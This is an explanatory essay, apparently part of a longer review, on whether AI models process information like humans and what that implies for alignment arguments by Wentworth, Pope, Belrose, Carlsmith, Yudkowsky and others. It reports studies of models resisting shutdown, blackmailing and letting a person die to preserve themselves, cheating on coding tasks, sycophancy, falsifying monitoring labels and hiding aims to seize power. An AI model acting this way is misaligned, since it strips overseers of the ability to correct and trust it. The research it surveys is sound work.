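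Interventions can mislead when they put a model in an unusual state, because it may not behave as it normally does. Some of the swaps in Claude worked only at unnatural strengths. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, for example, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym components to six times their usual activity. The analysis was also slow, taking them a few hours to understand the steps behind each short prompt.

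In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from explaining networks fully to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Lindsey noted that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. This difficulty matters more for claims that a model never uses a method than for claims that it does. Researchers can show that Claude uses memorised sums of single digits by finding one path that uses them and affects the answer, but to show that it never carries, they would have to account for nearly everything that contributes to the answer.

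### Matching claims to evidence

Researchers also describe AI systems as deceiving, scheming or trying to preserve themselves. These descriptions often suggest a human-like process when the evidence is only about behaviour. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the evidence for such claims into three levels.

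| Level | What the evidence shows | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often a model does something in a given test | Monitoring, further study and public disclosure |
| Functional | That the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic use | Limits on deployment, or regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | Why the model does it | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

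The levels describe what a result allows researchers to claim, and a study can reach the third without reaching the second. For example, researchers found in one set of experiments that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and they linked this to self-preservation. Later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and a push to finish the task. The sabotage was real, but the original experiments hadn't shown why it happened.

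Even behavioural results can depend on the scoring. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tested two probes that other researchers had built to detect deception. The probes often flagged text that wasn't meant to deceive, such as open sarcasm or a line the model was told to translate. As with the running total in the tiny network, a probe's success doesn't establish what the model is doing.

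In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Removing it stopped the refusals and left the models' general abilities almost unchanged. This is good causal evidence about refusal in those models, but showing that they refuse for the reasons people do would require a matching account of what happens in people.

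Some critics worry that safety measures can't wait for evidence of this kind. Demands for more proof delayed tobacco regulation long after the harms were apparent, and missing a catastrophic risk could do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They object to describing uncertain evidence as settled, which can misdirect limited resources and make later warnings less credible.

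This is a good reply, because people often act on risks they don't fully understand. A bank can lock an account after a suspicious payment without knowing who made it. The reply is less helpful when the precaution is disruptive, such as withdrawing a widely used model. Gupta and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed dangers, but they don't say how to weigh the two.

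### The human method is uncertain too

These tests all compare a network with a proposed method, so someone still has to show that people use that method. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can change a network's activity at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Electrical stimulation can disrupt someone's arithmetic, but it can't replace a running total of 3 with one of 9. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists human brains among the systems researchers have studied with this theory, but cites only two studies of them.

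Better access to the brain wouldn't by itself settle whether a network uses a human method. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine being able to record and alter every neuron at will, and note that many philosophers and scientists think we would still be far from understanding thought. Researchers have nearly that much access to Claude and can still explain only some of what it does.

Psychologists have to infer people's methods mostly from response times, errors and what people say they did. Even for adding three small numbers, Geiger and colleagues say only that a person "might" add the first two and then the third. For 7 + 5 + 3, some people probably first add 7 and 5 to get 12, while others notice that 7 and 3 make 10. Showing the numbers one at a time and stopping people after the second would show whether they keep a running total, but it would also push them towards keeping one.

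GPT-2 small's partial fit to the running-total method looks like evidence that it doesn't use a human method only if people use the running-total method consistently. If people also switch methods from one sum to another, GPT-2's mixture of methods could be a similarity. To find out, researchers would need to know which sums lead people to switch and whether GPT-2 switches on the same ones.

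## How much optimism about AI alignment rests on human-like processing?

Developers do most of their alignment work on a chat model after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers, and a training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works well enough for most everyday uses. The dispute is about more capable systems, which may act for long periods without supervision and could do great harm if they pursued the wrong goals.

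Many optimists expect alignment to go well because networks learn from human data. Their case is a chain with four links:

1. Networks acquire human concepts.
2. These include concepts of value, such as honesty and harm.
3. Training makes those concepts guide what the network does.
4. The concepts keep guiding it in new situations, and when it searches hard for ways to reach a goal.

The argument fails if any link fails. Even if each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be only a 41% chance that all four hold.

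The first two links have the most support. Learning concepts such as promises, lies and cruelty, at least well enough for ordinary cases, helps a language model predict human text. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution. Natural selection couldn't give people a direct motive to spread their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept, whereas a language model already has a concept of honesty when developers start to shape its behaviour. Researchers also often find recognisable concepts inside models, though Carlsmith warns of strong selection effects in this evidence.

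The third link is harder to support, because knowing a value is different from being motivated by it. A con artist needs to know how honest people talk, and a model that writes convincing villains needs a concept of cruelty. Nate Soares, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, wrote in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that nobody ever disputed that AI could work out what people want, but he doubts that it would care. A model's sensible answers to moral questions are therefore good evidence for the second link but weak evidence for the third.

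### Wentworth's one chance in ten

John Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis would support the first two links, estimated probabilities for a similar chain in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He thought a network would need to represent human values in a simple form that further training could use, because good predictions alone weren't enough. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain her values, but nobody would know where to find them. Some networks represent trees simply, as a single direction in their activity, even though trees are as messy a product of evolution as human values are. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would also end up with a simple representation of human values.

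He was much less confident that training would make a network act on it, because people's ratings are only a proxy for their values. If raters approve of the honest answer 95 times in 100 and of a flattering falsehood the other five, a network that is always honest gets approval 95% of the time, while one that predicts the raters' reactions gets it every time. A small amount of noisy training would barely distinguish the two strategies, so the network might end up honest because it already has the concept. Enough training would favour predicting the raters' reactions.

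Wentworth's hope therefore depends on the data being good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the raters work. He thought data might never meet both conditions, and gave this step a 10% to 20% chance. Multiplying by 70% gives 7% to 14%, which he summarised as about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run.

These are one person's guesses from 2020, but the proxy problem is real. In 2025, an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, as we'd expect if training rewarded it for pleasing people. Users could easily see that failure, but Wentworth worried more about failures that nobody sees. When developers keep whichever systems seem to behave well, they are also selecting for systems whose bad behavior goes unnoticed.

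### Pope's argument that few kinds of mind are possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and a prominent pessimist about AI, has pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with every human in one tiny corner. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, calls this picture extremely misleading. He argues that few learning methods produce powerful minds, and that the successful ones resemble the brain's, relying mostly on prediction, with a little reinforcement. He adds that most of the training data is human text, which should make the resulting minds even more humanlike. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%.

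As evidence, he cites research that joined parts of separately trained networks, and an image classifier that researchers trained by adjusting only 40 numbers instead of nearly 30 million. Both results suggest that similar training produces similar networks, but neither compares a network with a person. Even 40 numbers also allow wide variation, since just two settings for each would give about a trillion combinations.

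A narrow range of minds can also include both good and bad ones. People have similar brains and grow up among other people, yet some of them become murderers. Pope's argument gives some reason to expect that networks will have recognisably human concepts, but it tells us less about which of those concepts will guide their behaviour.

Pessimists often argue that evolution selected people for having children but produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Pope replies that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and its rewards, whereas training adjusts the network that makes the decisions. People like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward, so he concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know, which raises Wentworth's proxy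 problem again.

### "AI is easy to control" and Byrnes's reply

Later in 2023, Nora Belrose and Pope put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% in their essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much better tools, because they can read and adjust every weight, control everything the system sees, and repeat an experiment exactly. The essay uses children to show how much even crude methods can achieve, so its argument doesn't require AI to resemble people.

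Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replied that children turn out kind mainly because they are born with drives towards compassion and fitting in, rather than because of how their parents raise them, and that nobody knows how to write those drives down. If so, the success of ordinary upbringing is weak evidence of what rewards would do to a network without those drives. Soares objected that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them.

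Byrnes mainly objects that Belrose and Pope treat language models as evidence about all future AI. He expects powerful AI to work more like a brain, changing its own weights as it thinks and keeping what it wants separate from what it expects. Belrose and Pope argue that training would dismantle a secret plan to kill people, because its circuitry could do something more useful. Byrnes points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose denies that her argument depends on language models, and says it should hold for any AI whose weights developers can optimise directly.

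Human-like processing doesn't by itself make an AI system safe. Byrnes fears a system that would process information more like a human than a language model does, and he thinks this would make some of the usual reassurances fail.

### Garriga-Alonso's argument from behaviour

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, bases his optimism mostly on how models behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he discusses an experiment in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. The agent almost never behaved this way when its instructions strongly discouraged it, but did so almost every time when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought its managers wanted.

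He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who used a lie-detecting probe to set the rewards during training and cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Models cheat on their tasks less than he would have expected, and he has never seen a model's written reasoning reveal a plan to take over the world. He believes models learn what is good and bad from text, and that a little further training pushes them into a "good attractor", a stable pattern of good behaviour.

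The trading experiment is good evidence that clear instructions controlled the model in that setting. The written reasoning is weaker evidence, since Claude's written steps don't always match its internal ones. But in July 2026, Anthropic described four less reassuring cases, in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower might come from a concern for ethics, in which case a human value would be guiding the model in a way its developers hadn't intended.

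Garriga-Alonso says he isn't fully convinced of his own thesis. His biggest objection is that current models may behave well only because they aren't yet capable of taking over.

### What emergent misalignment says about good and bad

One experiment seemed to show that models have a general concept of good and bad, and that it affects what they do. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

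*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues used 6,000 code examples, and that the share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the result.

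An optimist might say that good behaviour should also spread from one area to another, because the model groups insecure code with other bad things. A pessimist might say that a few thousand examples undid a great deal of careful training. Both could be right, but the model became more likely to cause harm even though it could presumably still recognise it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, training the Assistant to write insecure code would suggest that it is the kind of character who does such things. They recommend reasoning about AI assistants in human terms, but are unsure how complete their account is.

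Nadaf found evidence for this in an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after being told the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful. The differences in the model's activity pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. When he added the directions from the speaker comparison to the original model, its rate of misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4%.

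This is good causal evidence that the structure existed before the harmful training. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have prevented the initial learning and not only its generalisation to other behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control in a wider set of four models. Amplifying single features, some related to sarcasm or deception, produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

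Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that models have one general direction for badness. They fine-tuned copies of two models on different harmful or odd datasets, extracted a "misalignment direction" from each copy, and compared the directions using a similarity score, where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
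|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. The effects would not be opposite if both directions represented a single scale from good to bad.

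The row on unpopular tastes is especially odd. The assistant in that dataset says, for example, that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos, and few people would put bad taste in music in the same category as dangerous medical advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also cites a finding that training on incorrect mathematics makes models more inclined to evil. If models have a general concept of badness, its boundaries seem to differ from the human concept's. Part of the similarity may also come from the conversational format that the medical and taste datasets share, since the similarity fell sharply when Li and colleagues rewrote the data as code.

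Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuned models take on an evil character. They found that these models misbehaved more on questions that resembled their training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and misbehaviour, and that models only told to be evil showed no such pattern. But the correlations for the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, with an average of −0.08, and in Olmo the evil prompt and the fine-tuning gave almost the same result. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the highest correlation and averaged the questions in small groups, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation. And a model that had taken on an evil character might still show it more in some settings than in others.

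If there is a character, it isn't always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. The models' self-descriptions are therefore poor evidence of whether they are aligned, though this mismatch doesn't make them inhuman, since people who do harm often think well of themselves too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to simulate characters.

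These experiments suggest that models have broad structures that link several kinds of bad answer and influence behaviour. They give little support to the stronger claim that a model has a single concept of good and bad that matches a person's and that developers could reliably use to steer the model towards good behaviour.

### When much depends on a moral concept

A model could have a single concept of goodness and act on it faithfully, even though the concept is slightly wrong. Jan Kulveit distinguishes between natural and convergent abstractions. If goodness is a natural abstraction, strong optimisation shouldn't pull a capable model's concept of it away from ours. If it is only convergent, the two concepts may match in ordinary cases but diverge under strong optimisation, as with adversarial images.

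A model that advises doctors might have a concept of success in which patients are well, or one in which patients say they are well. The two agree for most patients, and a doctor can overrule the advice when they don't. If the same model ran a whole health service and searched for the policy that scored highest, it might find that changing what patients say is easier than curing them. The error would be present in both roles, but it would do little damage until the model had power and was searching for high-scoring policies.

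Kulveit's own example is Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024. Its behaviour has led some people to believe that models can learn a general and perhaps natural concept of good through training. Kulveit thinks the model may be genuinely good and still unsafe to rely on for much more than it does now. Handing important decisions to such systems looks much safer if the model's concept of good is natural. If the concept is only convergent, further reinforcement learning could exploit the places where it differs from ours. He says he doesn't know which is true, and ordinary conversations can't settle it.

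We have some reason to expect the weaker kind of agreement on morality. People's moral instincts probably evolved because our ancestors lived in large cooperating groups. A network can learn from text how people use moral words without acquiring the instincts that keep people's use of them roughly consistent.

### Are the motives of AI alien?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the third link altogether. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to cause good behaviour during training. They think at least one drive will probably be open-ended, meaning the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. A superintelligent AI would then take what it needed, and everyone would die as a side effect.

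Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, examine the evidence for this. The authors founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They list six kinds of case from the book's online appendix:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die in order to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario.
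- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human. Hitler, after all, was a real person.

These cases are weak evidence for either side, because a model trained on human writing would probably misbehave in human-sounding ways whether its underlying drives were human or alien. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to good behaviour, calling a model's friendliness weak evidence about its motives because developers trained it to seem friendly. By that standard, a model's imitation of a Nazi is also weak evidence about its motives. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often count the bad cases and ignore the good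 ones.

Carlsmith also observes that misbehaving models have mostly pursued recognisable goals, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. Yet he finds some of the models' published private reasoning creepy, and he thinks it quite plausible that their motives are alien.

Barnett and colleagues overreach as well. Human-like drives would be little comfort in a superintelligence, since an extremely powerful and selfish person would also be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI will pass through intermediate stages, when developers can notice and fix problems as engineers did with cars and planes. That is a reasonable hope for visible problems, but it offers less protection against a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

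Claims that neural networks are alien need the same kind of evidence as claims that they are like us. An alien method isn't enough to establish an alien motive, as Claude's way of adding shows. Pessimists would need to point to behaviour that we would expect from an alien motive but not from imitation of people. Someone who only urges caution needs less evidence, because nobody has shown the motives to be safe. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, and a claim that confident needs a great deal of support.

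### Why safe refusal may not need human motives

Carlsmith grants the pessimists that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as possible would create a world with almost nothing people value. But he argues that developers don't need to build an AI that anyone would trust with that much power, only one that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue, such as resisting shutdown or seizing control.

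Almost any long-term goal, including a good one, gives an AI some reason to seek power, because power helps with most goals. An AI with perfect human values might take over the world for everyone's benefit. Making an AI's goals more human is therefore not enough to stop it from taking over, and the AI would also need a reason not to.

That could be a rule about actions instead of outcomes. A person with a rule against lying won't tell a lie, even if refusing leads her to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI could choose actions by whether they follow its instructions, even when following them leads to its own shutdown.

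Carlsmith then imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain cases. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty will keep the second safe too, unless the two concepts differ in a situation where the AI could do serious damage. People's concepts of honesty also differ in unusual cases, but we don't usually conclude from this that one of them is dishonest.

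Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A network can label new photographs of cats reliably even though its concept of a cat isn't quite human. Producing the most cat-like image possible is harder, because the search will tend to find images where the network's concept differs from ours. He thinks that refusing dangerous actions is more like labelling photographs. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing she could say.

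This reasoning holds when an AI's situation offers few rogue plans but breaks down when it offers many. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's rule catches 99.9% of rogue plans and that its misses are independent. If the situation offers 50 such plans, there is about a 5% chance that the rule misses at least one. If it offers 100,000, the rule will miss about 100, and an AI searching for the most effective plan may well pick one of those. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. A perfectly human concept of honesty wouldn't solve it, because people can do enormous harm without lying.

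This is why Carlsmith also wants developers to restrict an AI's options for going rogue, and why he is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate capability than about superintelligence. If the rule is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, but if it is absolute, the AI may become too cautious to be useful.

Pessimists have argued that values are fragile, meaning that a small error in a long-term goal ruins the outcome. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a similar argument that refusal is fragile, meaning that a small error in an AI's rules would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. It is fair to ask for one, but the lack of such an argument doesn't show that refusal is robust. His evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations comes from models that had no real chance of taking over. An AI might also behave well to hide its aims, a possibility that makes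 him very worried. He calls reliance on AIs with strange motives extremely dangerous, and hopes that early systems can help people find a better way.

### What each argument needs

| Argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Pope: networks form values much as people do | Similar learning processes |
| Wentworth: training makes a network use its model of human values | A shared concept of human values that also guides action |
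| Handing decisions to a model because it understands goodness | Shared moral concepts that still agree under strong optimisation |
| Belrose and Pope: developers have better tools than parents | Methods of control that work, whatever the AI is like |
| Garriga-Alonso: models already behave well | Reliable behaviour that continues as models improve |
| Barnett and colleagues: developers can fix problems as they arise | Reliable behaviour, and problems that show up early |
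| Carlsmith: an AI can refuse to go rogue for alien reasons | Reliable refusal in the dangerous situations it actually meets |

Only the first argument depends on anything close to a claim about human-like processing, and that claim concerns how values form, not how a mind reads a sentence or adds two numbers. A model could match the timing of the brain's response to every word in a story and still have terrible motives. Most evidence from brain recordings therefore has little direct bearing on whether AI will be safe.

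Human-like processing could still help indirectly. If an AI sorted actions into honest and dishonest ones exactly as people do, people could predict how it would classify actions in untested situations. Carlsmith treats this as one of several possible sources of confidence. Without it, developers have to rely more on testing, and they can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to take over.
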